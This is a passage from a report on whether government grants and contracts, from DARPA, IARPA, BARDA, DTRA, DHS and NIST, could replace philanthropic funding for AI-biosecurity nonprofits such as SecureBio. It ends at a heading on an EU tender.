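# Government grants and contracts as replacement funding for AI-biosecurity nonprofits

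## Who pays AI-biosecurity nonprofits now, and why might they turn to government?

AI-biosecurity nonprofits test, research or advise on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects biological threats and defences. AI models that help scientists design vaccines may also help someone build a dangerous pathogen, and these organisations try to measure and reduce that risk. Some run biological evaluations, which test how much an AI model could help a person with biological work, including harmful work. Others look for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, or write software that DNA manufacturers can use to screen orders for the genes of dangerous organisms. Many also advise legislators, officials and AI companies.

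A few philanthropic funders pay for most of the work AI-biosecurity nonprofits do. If one of them left, governments would be the obvious source of replacement money, since they spend far more on biosecurity than foundations do and have recently begun to buy AI evaluations.

SecureBio, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, does both evaluation and detection. Its AI team wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark that compares AI models with human experts. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited the team's evaluations in safety documents for major releases. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss foundation with about ten staff, publishes free software for screening DNA orders. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, IBBIS started with $3 million from Founders Pledge,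 a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a university centre that works mainly on policy. Its publications include a 2024 preprint on which biological capabilities AI evaluations should test first. In 2023 it received $10 million over three years from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025). Another donor gave it $1,076,000 in general support on the advice of the grantmaker Sentinel Bio, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit with a biosecurity programme, won a grant from OpenAI in August 2026 for an international system to share warnings about AI-related biological threats. Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons* reports that OpenAI chose 14 organisations from more than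 400 applicants.

Open Philanthropy has also funded policy and technology groups. Its *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* grants database includes $6.53 million for the Council on Strategic Risks, $4.6 million for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and $0.9 million for Blueprint Biosecurity, which develops protective equipment and ways of disinfecting air.

### SecureBio's accounts

SecureBio's revenue in 2024 was $7,324,329, according to *SECUREBIO INC*, its entry in Impala's database of nonprofit finances. Contributions made up $6,816,844 of that, or 93%. SecureBio received no government grants in 2023 or 2024. It spent $4,251,865 in 2024, nearly half of it on fees to outside service providers and about a third on salaries and benefits.

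A zero for government grants does not rule out government income. US nonprofits report government grants and fees for services separately to the tax authority, and a government contract usually counts as a fee. SecureBio's income from services rose from $18,529 in 2023 to $326,249 in 2024, and some of this could have come from a public body. Even if all of it had, government would have supplied about 4% of SecureBio's income in 2024. Mueller and Donoughe report that SecureBio's AI team has since added contracts with US and EU bodies. They also mention licence fees from AI companies and a new multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving.

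SecureBio also ended 2024 with a surplus of about $3.07 million, nearly nine months of spending at that year's rate. The surplus probably makes its finances look stronger than they were, because American accounting rules generally require a nonprofit to record a firm multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it. Part of the surplus may have been money for 2025 and later.

Grantable's *Securebio Inc*, a compilation of donors' tax filings, lists eight grantmakers that gave SecureBio a total of $4.6 million in 2023 and 2024. About 86% of that came from three of them: Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants ($1.93 million), the Aphorism Foundation ($1.16 million) and Founders Pledge ($0.89 million). SecureBio recorded $11.1 million in contributions over the same two years, so the filings account for only about 41% of the money. They do not include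 gifts that individuals make directly.

The table combines the grants listed on two of Open Philanthropy's own pages, *SecureBio — General Support* and *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*.

| Grant to SecureBio | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| General support (November 2024) | $4,000,000 over three years | Any part of SecureBio's mission |
| Nucleic Acid Observatory | $3,430,000 | Sequencing and research on pandemic early warning |
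| Biosecurity research | $1,420,937 over three years | Research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology |
| Pathogen early warning | $570,000 | One detection project |
| AI benchmark improvements (March 2025) | $37,000 | A study of how groups of experts score on the Virology Capabilities Test |
| AI capabilities dashboard | $18,550 | A website that tracks AI models' results on biology tests |

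The six grants add up to about $9.5 million. (An older Open Philanthropy page lists $340,000 for the early-warning project, presumably before a top-up.) The $4 million is unrestricted, so the recipient may spend it on any part of its mission. Spread evenly over three years, each year's share would cover a little under a third of SecureBio's 2024 expenses.

Unrestricted money matters out of proportion to its share of the budget. It can pay for administrative work such as bookkeeping, which few donors want to fund. SecureBio spent $865,806 on administration in 2024, about a fifth of its expenses. Unrestricted money also lets an organisation start on a new threat before anyone has agreed to fund the project, or keep a specialist on the payroll between projects.

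### The risk in a short list of funders

The best available estimate of how concentrated the field's funding is dates from early 2024 and is rough. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a study done under contract to Open Philanthropy, puts all biosecurity philanthropy at about $1 billion a year. Most of it goes to vaccines, disease surveillance, antimicrobial resistance and basic research on pathogens. The study's guess is that at most 5% goes to work on catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. Funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, supply about 4% of the total. If nearly all of their money goes to catastrophic risks, they provide at least four-fifths of the philanthropic funding for that work.

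The author accepted this inference when a reader drew it, but was "not hugely confident" in it. The study took no more than 40 hours, and a small error in either percentage would change the answer a lot. It is more telling that the author struggled to find any work explicitly on AI and biology that such funders, usually Open Philanthropy, were not paying for.

Later figures suggest the largest funder's giving has kept growing. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations*, a second-hand compilation, counts more than $90 million from Open Philanthropy to the groups it covers. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists more than $260 million across over 140 grants. In its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, Coefficient Giving said it expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity that year.

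Dependence on one funder is dangerous even if the funder is generous and competent. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Lewars (2026) proposes testing for it by asking whether anyone else could become the majority funder if the main one left. Lewars believes that many Coefficient Giving grantees would fail this test, so a single programme officer's judgement can decide whether an organisation survives. Dependence also affects organisations that never lose a grant. Lewars recalls strategy meetings in which staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

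The article acknowledges that Lewars has an interest in its conclusion, as the head of a firm that advises donors and manages its own fund. It covers philanthropy in general and has no data on biosecurity. But the test fits what is known about this field, and Lewars takes the main objection seriously. The objection is that when several funders act independently, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them. This has some force in biosecurity, where a careless project could spread dangerous knowledge. Lewars answers that it is a reason to have a handful of professional funders who consult each other, rather than one funder that nobody checks.

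The FTX Future Fund is the standard example of a funder that collapsed. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders financed the fund, which opened in February 2022 with pandemic prevention among its funding areas. That November, FTX went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Many grantees never received money the fund had promised them. Lewars points out that the damage was severe even though FTX supplied only a fairly small part of the money in its network of charities.

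A funder can also stay in the field but stop prioritising a particular kind of work. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving placed sequencing-based pathogen detection outside its core priorities and said it was much less likely to fund applications in such areas. It had previously helped SecureBio build such a detection system. AI evaluations, policy and advocacy remained priorities. An organisation with one major funder may therefore be more likely to lose funding for some of its programmes than for others.

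Small organisations are less able to absorb a funding shock. IBBIS hosts a consortium that works out which DNA sequences screening software should flag. In *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* (2026), an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, the organisers asked for up to $75,000, partly as a reserve in case members pay late.

### New private money, and the case for public money

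The field still has private donors. By August 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had granted SecureBio's detection division $17.2 million, nearly twice the total of the six Open Philanthropy grants. The foundation has also committed to invest at least $1 billion within a year across several areas, including resilience to AI, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. SecureBio is also one of 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million from the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

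Older foundations are starting to fund this work too, but their money does not always reach AI-biosecurity nonprofits. In September 2026 the Hewlett Foundation gave the University of Virginia $3.4 million to study whether AI test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory. About 150 students will write or correct laboratory protocols using either an AI model or a web search, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). A private company, Signature Science, will then test the protocols without knowing which group wrote them. An AI-biosecurity nonprofit could have bid for much the same work.

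The new money makes these nonprofits less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but much of it comes from the AI industry, whose products they evaluate. SecureBio says that the OpenAI Foundation grant can be spent only on detection and doesn't limit what any part of the organisation may publish or say. The evaluation team has its own leadership and budget. These are sensible safeguards against direct pressure, but they do less to reduce the incentive to stay on good terms with a donor who might give again. That incentive gives an evaluator a reason to want a funder that does not sell AI models.

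Governments also attract nonprofits because their budgets are large. The 2024 study estimated that governments worldwide spend up to $100 billion a year on biosecurity, and that the US spent $24.3 billion in 2023. Most of this pays for vaccines, surveillance and research on pathogens, so the part that an AI-biosecurity nonprofit could compete for is far smaller. Some new public money is meant for work that combines AI and biology. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £300 million in backing (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). Of this, £100 million is public money (Stan, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Companies are contributing up to £200 million in credits and access to models, which can't be used to pay salaries.

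Philanthropists and nonprofits already seem to expect government to take over funding for pathogen detection once philanthropy has paid for a demonstration. SecureBio plans to use the OpenAI Foundation's money to cut the time from sample to result from fourteen days to three, and to show philanthropic and government funders what a larger system would cost. Coefficient Giving treats detection as a lower priority, but lists advocacy for sustained government funding of detection among the projects it would like to support. This arrangement suits a monitoring network that has to run every day for decades much better than it suits policy advocacy, because a government has little reason to pay for campaigns to influence its own policy.

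### Grants, contracts and other forms of public money

Governments usually fund a project or buy a product, whereas a foundation can support an organisation as a whole. There are exceptions on both sides. The OpenAI Foundation's grant resembles a government project in having targets for speed, volume and new cities, and EU law allows operating grants, which help pay the running costs of a body whose aims match an EU policy. But a government award like SecureBio's $4 million in general support would be unusual, especially in the United States.

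Under the US Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency makes a grant when it mainly wants to support work that serves a public purpose, and it attaches conditions to how the money is used. It signs a contract when it mainly wants to acquire specified work or results for the government's own use. An agency would normally use a grant to pay a nonprofit to study how AI changes biological risk and share the findings with the field. It would need a contract to order a set of test questions for its own staff to run on AI models.

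A cooperative agreement has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work, for instance by helping to design the experiments. An "other transaction" is an agreement that is not a contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Congress has allowed certain agencies, including the Defense Department, to use it for research and prototypes. Most procurement rules do not apply, so the two sides can negotiate matters such as accounting and ownership of the results. This can help a small nonprofit that has never worked for the government, if it has someone who can negotiate.

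Public announcements of such awards often give the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under an agreement, rather than the obligation, which is the amount it has committed to pay. Suppose an agency signs a five-year agreement with a ceiling of $5 million, then places a single task order (a specific paid job under the agreement) for $300,000. The announcement will probably give the $5 million figure, but the nonprofit can safely count on only $300,000 when hiring staff.

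## What do DARPA, IARPA, BARDA and DTRA pay for?

A nonprofit looking for US government money to replace a philanthropic grant would probably start with four agencies. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) belong to the Defense Department. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works for the intelligence agencies, and the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is part of the health department. All four pay outside organisations for work on biological threats, but they want technologies, research results and services that serve their own missions.

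These agencies invite most research proposals through a broad agency announcement, a public notice that describes the problems an agency wants researchers to work on. Applicants propose their own projects, whereas bidders in an ordinary tender all offer to deliver the same thing. Applicants usually send a short abstract or white paper first, and write a full proposal only if the agency invites one. Reviewers judge each proposal against published criteria and do not rank it against the others. The format suits a small organisation with an original idea, but an agency can keep an announcement open for years and fund few of the proposals it receives.

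### DARPA

DARPA pays for early, risky research that could give US forces a large technical advantage or stop an adversary from gaining one. *Biological Technologies* (2025), the latest general announcement from DARPA's Biological Technologies Office, issued in October, lists about 40 topics, from battlefield medicine to new materials. Several are close to the work of AI-biosecurity nonprofits. DARPA wants new ways to assess biological foundation models, which are large AI models trained on biological data such as DNA and protein sequences. It also wants research on the safety and security of AI that speeds up biology, on detecting new or engineered pathogens, and on tracing them to their source.

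The office will not fund work that mainly yields "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice", which probably rules out a lot of useful biosecurity work. DARPA might pay SecureBio to invent a much faster way of finding an unknown virus in wastewater, but it probably wouldn't pay for sampling the same sewers every week. Updating a benchmark for each new AI model would also be hard to present as a breakthrough.

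Successful applicants receive a contract, a cooperative agreement or an "other transaction", but not an ordinary grant. Nonprofits, companies, universities and foreign organisations can apply. DARPA excludes government bodies and government-sponsored research centres. Applicants do not have to contribute their own money. The DARPA listing on the federal grants site gives no minimum or maximum award and no total budget. The only dollar figure in the announcement is a $2 million limit for a fast track, on which DARPA aims to make the award within 30 days of selecting a proposal.

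The announcement closed on 30 September 2026. It replaced an earlier DARPA announcement, so another will probably follow, though DARPA does not appear to have posted one by early December.

DARPA also runs prize competitions. In its Bio-Attribution Challenge, which began in March 2026, teams first had to identify pathogens in complex environmental samples and then work out where engineered ones came from. In the final round, they had 24 hours to process between 600 and 800 terabytes of data, according to DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026). The team Crits-Christoph & Hakim won the $50,000 first prize in that round, Team Kannadasan won $30,000, and the company Aclid won $10,000. University laboratories, including one at Carnegie Mellon, received recognition but no money.

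The whole competition paid out $180,000. A prize that size can bring a small team to an agency's attention, but it can't support a research programme. Entrants also have to pay for the work before they know whether they will win.

### IARPA

IARPA funds research that might help intelligence agencies collect, analyse and protect information. It usually sets up a programme around one problem, chooses several teams to work on it in parallel, and has other organisations test their results.

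The IARPA program closest to the work of AI-biosecurity nonprofits was Functional Genomic and Computational Assessment of Threats, or Fun GCAT, which ran from June 2017 to September 2022. Software for screening DNA orders has traditionally compared each order with a list of known dangerous sequences. It can miss short fragments or heavily engineered genes, and an expert often has to check what it flags. Fun GCAT teams used neural networks to estimate which organism a sequence came from, what it did and how dangerous it was. IARPA's *Fun GCAT* reports stable performance on sequences shorter than 50 base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) and a 500-fold gain in computing efficiency over the best existing tools. Some researchers also built laboratory tests of what genes do and found new functions for dozens of virus genes.

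IARPA chose five lead organisations: Battelle, Harvard University, Signature Science, SRI International and Virginia Tech. Battelle and SRI are nonprofits, but also large research contractors with long experience of government work. Signature Science is the company that will test laboratory protocols in the University of Virginia's Hewlett-funded study.

Signature Science's awards give a rough idea of how large these contracts are. Its first Fun GCAT contract was worth $2.9 million, according to Intelligence Community News. Signature Science (2020) reported $1.9 million in funding for the third and final phase, to be shared with its partners. An award of that size would make a noticeable difference to a nonprofit with SecureBio's budget, but the nonprofit would have to deliver a specified piece of software in return.

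The second programme, Biointelligence and Biosecurity for the Intelligence Community (B24IC), began in 2023. Its aims included tracing biological material to its origin, sensing biological targets in difficult environments and protecting biological databases from attack. ODNI's *IARPA Pursuing Breakthrough Biointelligence and Biosecurity Innovations* (2023), a press release from the office that oversees IARPA, names nine lead organisations:

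- four companies: Exodigm Biosciences, Quantitative BioSciences, Ginkgo Bioworks and Raytheon BBN
- two universities: the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Georgia Tech, through its research institute
- three nonprofit research contractors: Battelle, MRIGlobal and Draper

IARPA's *B24IC* gives an end date of May 2025, so B24IC, like Fun GCAT, is over. Newcomers had little time to apply to either programme, as IARPA accepted proposals for about seven weeks for Fun GCAT and ten for B24IC.

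IARPA's choice of testers matters more for evaluators than the programmes' topics do. AI-biosecurity nonprofits are good at independent testing, but in both programmes IARPA gave that job mainly to government laboratories. Los Alamos tested results in both. Sandia and a Navy centre joined it for B24IC, while the Fun GCAT testers included Lawrence Livermore, an Army infectious disease institute and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. DARPA similarly had Lawrence Livermore prepare the data for its attribution challenge. These laboratories can handle secret material and already have the staff. A nonprofit would have to offer something they lack, such as a test set built by practising virologists.

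### BARDA

BARDA funds the development of vaccines, drugs, diagnostic tests and other medical products for pandemics and attacks, looking for those that could eventually win approval and reach patients. Its main broad agency announcement is for advanced development, which drug and diagnostics companies usually do. A small nonprofit would have a better chance with the EZ-BAA, a simplified announcement for early-stage technology.

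BARDA's *DRIVe EZ-BAA* is open to nonprofits, companies and universities in the United States and abroad. Applicants can request less than $750,000, normally for a project lasting 12 to 24 months. They first submit an abstract of up to 12,500 characters, and BARDA aims to reply within 30 to 90 days. BARDA expects to fund only 5–10% of applicants. Most initial awards are fixed-price contracts, and BARDA makes no grants under the announcement.

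The applicant must also contribute at least 30–50% of the project's total value. A nonprofit that wanted $700,000 from BARDA would need to supply at least $300,000 in cash, staff time, equipment or other resources. Money from other current government awards doesn't count. BARDA can waive the contribution if the applicant has no chance of benefiting from the project, now or later, but it counts staff training and technical know-how as benefits. A company can justify the cost as an investment in a product it hopes to sell, but a nonprofit would probably have to ask a philanthropist for the money, so this route is a poor replacement for philanthropy.

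Winners can later apply for up to $20 million more to develop the same technology. BARDA expects most of these follow-on awards to be between $2 million and $10 million. Awards of that size could change a small organisation's finances, but only if it has a product to develop.

BARDA accepts abstracts only on the areas of interest that are open, and these can change quickly. It amended the announcement 34 times in its first 25 months, according to its contract notice (BARDA, 2022). It opened an area called Stopping Secondary Spread on 18 January 2024 and paused it on 5 February, too soon for a nonprofit that needed three months to find a partner and raise its contribution. Another area, Agnostic Diagnostic, presumably concerned tests that don't require knowing in advance which pathogen to look for, which is close to the work of SecureBio's detection team. BARDA opened that area for about four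 months from September 2023 and about seven months from February 2024, pausing it after each period. The same nonprofit could have applied in either period if it started promptly.

The *Business Center* page of ASPR, BARDA's parent agency, still listed the simplified route in late 2026, with a closing date of October 2027. Even while an announcement is open, it may have no suitable area open.

BARDA's other recent offers also centre on products. ASPR (2026) plans to award up to $52.5 million in the next stage of a prize for antiviral drugs that work against whole families of viruses. BARDA also does a kind of field-building for medical technology firms through a network of accelerators, which help young companies and research teams find funding and partners. One member, the Science Center's *BARDA DRIVe Accelerator*, looks for technologies that are ready to move towards clinical development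 and sale.

### DTRA

DTRA's mission is to protect the United States and its allies from weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. It funds research and pays contractors to help other countries find and contain dangerous pathogens.

DTRA's *Fundamental Research to Counter Weapons of Mass Destruction (C-WMD)* (2024) is the only research announcement described here that mainly offers grants. It is open until September 2034. Grants range from about $25,000 to $1 million a year, including indirect costs, and can last up to five years. DTRA expects to make about 30 awards a year. It wants basic and early applied research on subjects such as detectors, diagnostics, medical treatments, protective equipment and decontamination.

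Nonprofits can apply to DTRA if most of their work is research, which probably suits SecureBio better than a group that mainly does policy work. DTRA may also favour projects in which universities do at least 30% of the work by value, and it prefers projects that support students. A university partner would therefore help a nonprofit's application. The nonprofit would also need to wait for DTRA to publish a suitable topic, because the agency warns that it has "extremely limited funding" for other ideas.

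DTRA sets aside part of the programme for education, including postdoctoral fellowships, visiting scientists and new courses. Of the four agencies, DTRA comes closest to paying for people to enter the field. The money must go to science, technology, engineering or mathematics programmes concerned with countering weapons of mass destruction, so a general fellowship in AI policy would not qualify.

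The agency's overseas work involves far larger sums. Under the Scientific and Technical Engagement Partnership (STEP), a contractor trains and advises laboratories and health agencies in partner countries to improve laboratory safety and help those countries detect and report outbreaks. Leidos, a large defence contractor, ran the first version. According to DTRA (2022), its contract was worth $170.2 million and ended in November 2022.

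DTRA's *Scientific and Technical Engagement Partnership (STEP 2.0)* (2024) invited bids for a successor in May 2024, with a deadline in early July. Four organisations bid, and only Battelle won. DTRA awarded the contract in January 2026, and Battelle (2026) announced it on 25 February. The contract is worth $52.9 million over its initial three years, and up to $93.3 million if DTRA extends it to five. HigherGov's *HDTRA126C0004* (2026), an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, shows that DTRA had obligated $9.5 million when the work began, about a tenth of the potential total.

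HigherGov also estimates that the work needs an average of 102 full-time staff, while IBBIS has about ten. A small nonprofit couldn't credibly bid to run all of STEP, so it would need Battelle to hire it for part of the work, such as teaching laboratories about DNA screening or testing a detection method.

DTRA's 2022 list of contracts included an agreement with the engineering company Black & Veatch that had a ceiling of $970 million. It also included a smaller overseas contract, worth $5.0 million, with the Wildlife Conservation Society for management, training and disease surveillance. The Society is a charity and held the contract directly, but it also runs the Bronx Zoo and has field staff in many countries, so it is hardly comparable to a specialist group of ten or twenty people.

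### The Department of Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security has recently shown more interest in using AI to detect biological threats. In September 2026 its Science and Technology Directorate opened a competition, with $999,990 in prizes, for algorithms that can find known, new and unknown threats in environmental metagenomic data (*Ready, Set...ID the Biothreat Challenge*, 2026). These data contain genetic material from everything in a sample, so the software must pick out a dangerous organism among thousands of harmless ones. SecureBio's detection team works on much the same problem.

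Entrants had until 14 October to apply. The competition starts with written proposals, moves on to prototypes and ends with a test on data whose contents the competitors do not know. *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection* (Camden, 2026) lists US citizens, companies, academic institutions and national laboratories among the eligible entrants, but does not mention nonprofits. Competitors keep the intellectual property they bring.

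The directorate may soon spend much more. Julie Brewer, one of its leaders, promised "large investments" in biosurveillance at an event (Wilkinson, 2026, *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities*). The directorate plans to hire staff and may add test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It already tests detectors in the New York subway, often with about 16 technologies side by side. Brewer gave no budget, and the leaders spoke mostly about working with industry. A nonprofit with a working detection system should follow these plans closely, but it can't yet count on them for funding.

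### How often do small nonprofits win?

Fun GCAT, B24IC and STEP 2.0 together produced 15 lead awards. Large nonprofit contractors won six, including three for Battelle, while companies won five and universities four. Small specialist nonprofits won none. This small sample leaves out awards under the general announcements of DARPA, BARDA and DTRA, where a small nonprofit may have a better chance. Size alone does not seem to be the obstacle, since Exodigm Biosciences and Quantitative BioSciences are fairly small firms.

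The table uses 2025 fiscal year data from NCSES's *Preliminary federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*, a government survey of research spending. Most of the money not shown in the last three columns went to the government's own staff and laboratories, or to organisations abroad.

| Agency | All research and development | Companies | Universities | Nonprofits |
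|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | $4,404 million | $3,051 million | $719 million | $162 million (4%) |
| BARDA | $819 million | $613 million | $43 million | $43 million (5%) |
| DHS Science and Technology Directorate | $311 million | $82 million | $45 million | $41 million (13%) |

Even these shares overstate what small nonprofits receive, because the survey groups them with large organisations such as Battelle. The figures also cover every subject the agencies work on, and biosecurity is only a small part of DARPA's research. The survey does not report DTRA or IARPA separately.

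The budgets are unstable. In fiscal year 2024, BARDA obligated $1,489 million and the DHS directorate $459 million, according to NCSES's *Federal obligations for research and experimental development, by agency and performer*. The next year, BARDA's total fell by 45% and the directorate's by 32%. Nonprofits' share of BARDA's money rose only because companies received so much less.

Subcontracting looks like a more realistic way for nonprofits to get this funding, but it is hard to measure because public records usually name the lead organisation and often omit its partners. ExecutiveBiz reported that Signature Science worked with the University of Maryland, Rice University and a centre of Fraunhofer USA on the last phase of Fun GCAT. Fraunhofer USA is a nonprofit, but it belongs to one of Europe's largest research organisations. HigherGov showed no subcontracts under STEP 2.0 about four months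 into the work, though Battelle may not have reported any yet.

Federal rules give lead contractors little reason to look for nonprofit partners. Battelle has a subcontracting plan for STEP 2.0, and the Defense Department aims to send 30% of subcontracted money to small businesses. A nonprofit generally doesn't count as a small business, even if it has few employees, so it has to offer expertise the contractor can't easily find elsewhere to win a place on the team.

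### Which activities have a buyer?

Detection technology has the most potential buyers. IARPA funded DNA screening generously, but that programme ended in 2022. Tests of AI models are harder to sell to these agencies. DARPA's interest in assessing biological foundation models is promising, but SecureBio's best-known benchmark tests general-purpose AI models. Government AI institutes are more likely customers for it because they evaluate those models.

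None of these agencies has an obvious reason to pay for policy work or field-building. DARPA does invite research on the markets and financing of biotechnology, and an economist at a policy centre might be able to apply. But that research is very different from advising Congress on DNA screening rules, and even more different from campaigning for them. Field-building, such as conferences, career advice and introductions between researchers, may eventually help an agency, but it does not produce a result the agency can use or a product it can develop.

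The table shows which of the four agencies, or DHS, might fund each kind of work. A match means the subject fits an agency's stated interests or past programmes, not that money is available now.

| Nonprofit activity | Possible buyer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New methods for detecting pathogens | DARPA, DHS, DTRA; BARDA for medical tests | The method must be new or lead to a product |
| Running a detection network every day | DHS, if its biosurveillance plans go ahead | No published budget |
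| Software for screening DNA orders | DARPA; formerly IARPA | Fun GCAT has ended |
| Tests of biological foundation models | DARPA | Routine updates are unlikely to qualify |
| Tests of general-purpose AI models | Possibly DARPA | No programme dedicated to this work |
| Protective equipment | DTRA, DARPA | Must serve military needs |
| Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics | BARDA, DTRA, DARPA | BARDA's simplified route requires a large contribution |
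| Training foreign laboratories | DTRA | Usually requires a place on a large contractor's team |
| Science fellowships and courses | DTRA | Must concern weapons of mass destruction |
| Policy research and advice | None | Produces no technology for the agency |
| Advocacy | None | Outside all the agencies' programmes |
| Conferences, career support and other field-building | None, apart from DTRA's education money | Benefits the field more than a particular agency |
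| Unrestricted support | None | Agencies pay for defined projects |

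## What have government AI institutes bought from biosecurity nonprofits?

Several governments have set up bodies to test the most advanced general-purpose AI models (frontier models) for dangerous capabilities. In the United States, the main buyer of biological evaluations is a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), originally called the AI Safety Institute. The European Commission's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also pay outside organisations.

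All three institutes have hired small nonprofits, but mostly for small sums. SecureBio's agreement with NIST has a ceiling of $3 million, but the only order under it on public record by May 2026 was worth $331,800.

### How NIST chose its suppliers

NIST formally announced the purchase in April 2025, but it had started looking for suppliers the previous autumn. In a market-research notice, which did not commit it to buying anything, NIST asked organisations to describe their experience in up to 15 pages. It listed six kinds of work:

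- writing sets of questions and answers for automated tests of AI models
- red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful help from a model
- human uplift studies, which compare how well non-experts do laboratory work with and without AI
- testing models before and after their release
- developing new test methods, including automated tests based on the results of uplift studies
- finding ways to assess how well AI models can design biological material

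A supplier could offer just one of these services, which helped small organisations. For example, SecureBio could offer to write test questions even if it had no laboratory for uplift studies. NIST also wanted suppliers that had already assessed the chemical or biological capabilities of frontier models, and experience with AI in healthcare or drug development did not count.

These requirements favoured specialists over general consultancies, but also meant that somebody else had to pay for a supplier's first evaluations. SecureBio built its record while most of its income came from donations. A new nonprofit without a philanthropic funder would find it hard to qualify.

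| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2024 | Replies to the market-research notice are due |
| 2 April 2025 | NIST announces that it plans to invite bids |
| 22 April 2025 | NIST publishes the full request, with bids due on 9 May |
| 29 May 2025 | NIST changes the description of the work and moves the deadline to 17 June |
| 14 August 2025 | NIST makes agreements with five suppliers |
| 17 October 2025 | SecureBio's first task order takes effect |

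In the April announcement, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), NIST warned that it did not yet have all the approvals it needed to sign a contract. An executive order had told agencies to review their spending as part of the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. If the approvals never came, NIST could cancel the purchase and would not pay bidders for the time they had spent.

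The warning was still there on 29 May, when NIST issued its fourth amendment. The first three had answered bidders' questions, but this one changed the work and the bidding instructions, and left 19 days to respond. A small nonprofit therefore had to keep its specialists working on a bid without knowing whether NIST would be allowed to buy anything.

The approvals evidently came through, since on 14 August NIST chose Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. SecureBio was the only small specialist nonprofit among them. Signature Science belongs to a large research contractor, the Southwest Research Institute.

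One place in five is still a better result than in the IARPA and DTRA programmes, where small nonprofits won none of the 15 lead awards. It probably helped that NIST let organisations of any size or type bid, whereas agencies often reserve smaller purchases for small businesses, a category that generally excludes nonprofits.

NIST reserved the competition for small businesses when it bought tests of AI models' hacking abilities a few weeks later. It received two bids and chose a company called Analygence. According to HigherGov, that order is worth up to $2.1 million over one year, more than six times SecureBio's. A nonprofit specialising in cybersecurity evaluations could not have been the lead bidder.

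### Why the $3 million ceiling promises no income

Each of the five suppliers has a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for purchases the government may make later. Agencies use these agreements when they do not yet know what they will need, how much, or at what price, according to Federal Compass' record of SecureBio's agreement, *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. NIST commits money only when it places a task order, after agreeing with a supplier on a specific job and price.

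Under US procurement rules, a basic ordering agreement is not a contract and cannot promise future orders. NIST could let all five agreements expire without buying anything from four of the suppliers, and it would owe those four nothing. Its notice describes the work as required only "on an as needed basis".

An indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract gives a supplier slightly more protection because the government must buy at least a minimum amount. That promise makes the contract binding, as the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2024) explains in its terms for buying protective equipment. But the minimum can be tiny. A proposed NIH contract for scientific support would guarantee each winner only $2,000, against a combined ceiling of $3 billion, according to GovConWire.

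The five suppliers probably share NIST's $3 million ceiling. The award notice announces all five agreements together and gives a single "Total Agreement Ceiling Value" of $3 million. Signature Science (2025) also describes task orders "under a $3M ceiling". Federal Compass shows a $3 million ceiling for SecureBio's agreement alone, which could mean that each supplier has its own ceiling, but databases often list a shared ceiling in full against every supplier.

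NIST's use of simplified purchasing procedures also suggests that the ceiling was shared. In August 2025, those procedures normally covered purchases of up to $7.5 million, while five separate ceilings would have allowed $15 million.

If the five suppliers share the $3 million ceiling, the sums are small even if NIST spends all of it. The agreements ran for one year from 18 August 2025, and NIST may extend them a year at a time until August 2030. An equal split over five years would give each supplier $120,000 a year. NIST is unlikely to divide the money equally, and a supplier that wins several early orders could receive much more. But one order as large as the Analygence one would use about two-thirds of the total.

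### What NIST has ordered

SecureBio received its first order about nine weeks after the agreement. It was worth $331,800, or 11% of the ceiling. That would have covered about four weeks of SecureBio's spending at its 2024 rate.

SecureBio did not quickly receive a second order. In May 2026, Sweetspot, a commercial directory of federal contractors, still listed SecureBio's federal awards as totaling $331,800 and showed no subcontracts. The directory also shows that SecureBio registered as a federal supplier in March 2023, about two and a half years before its first order took effect.

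It is less clear how much the other four suppliers have received. They can offer services that SecureBio may not. For example, Signature Science advertises uplift studies under controlled laboratory conditions and has staff who assess both chemical and biological threats. NIST's agreements cover both subjects, so some of the money under the ceiling will probably go to chemistry.

### The EU's tender for AI safety work

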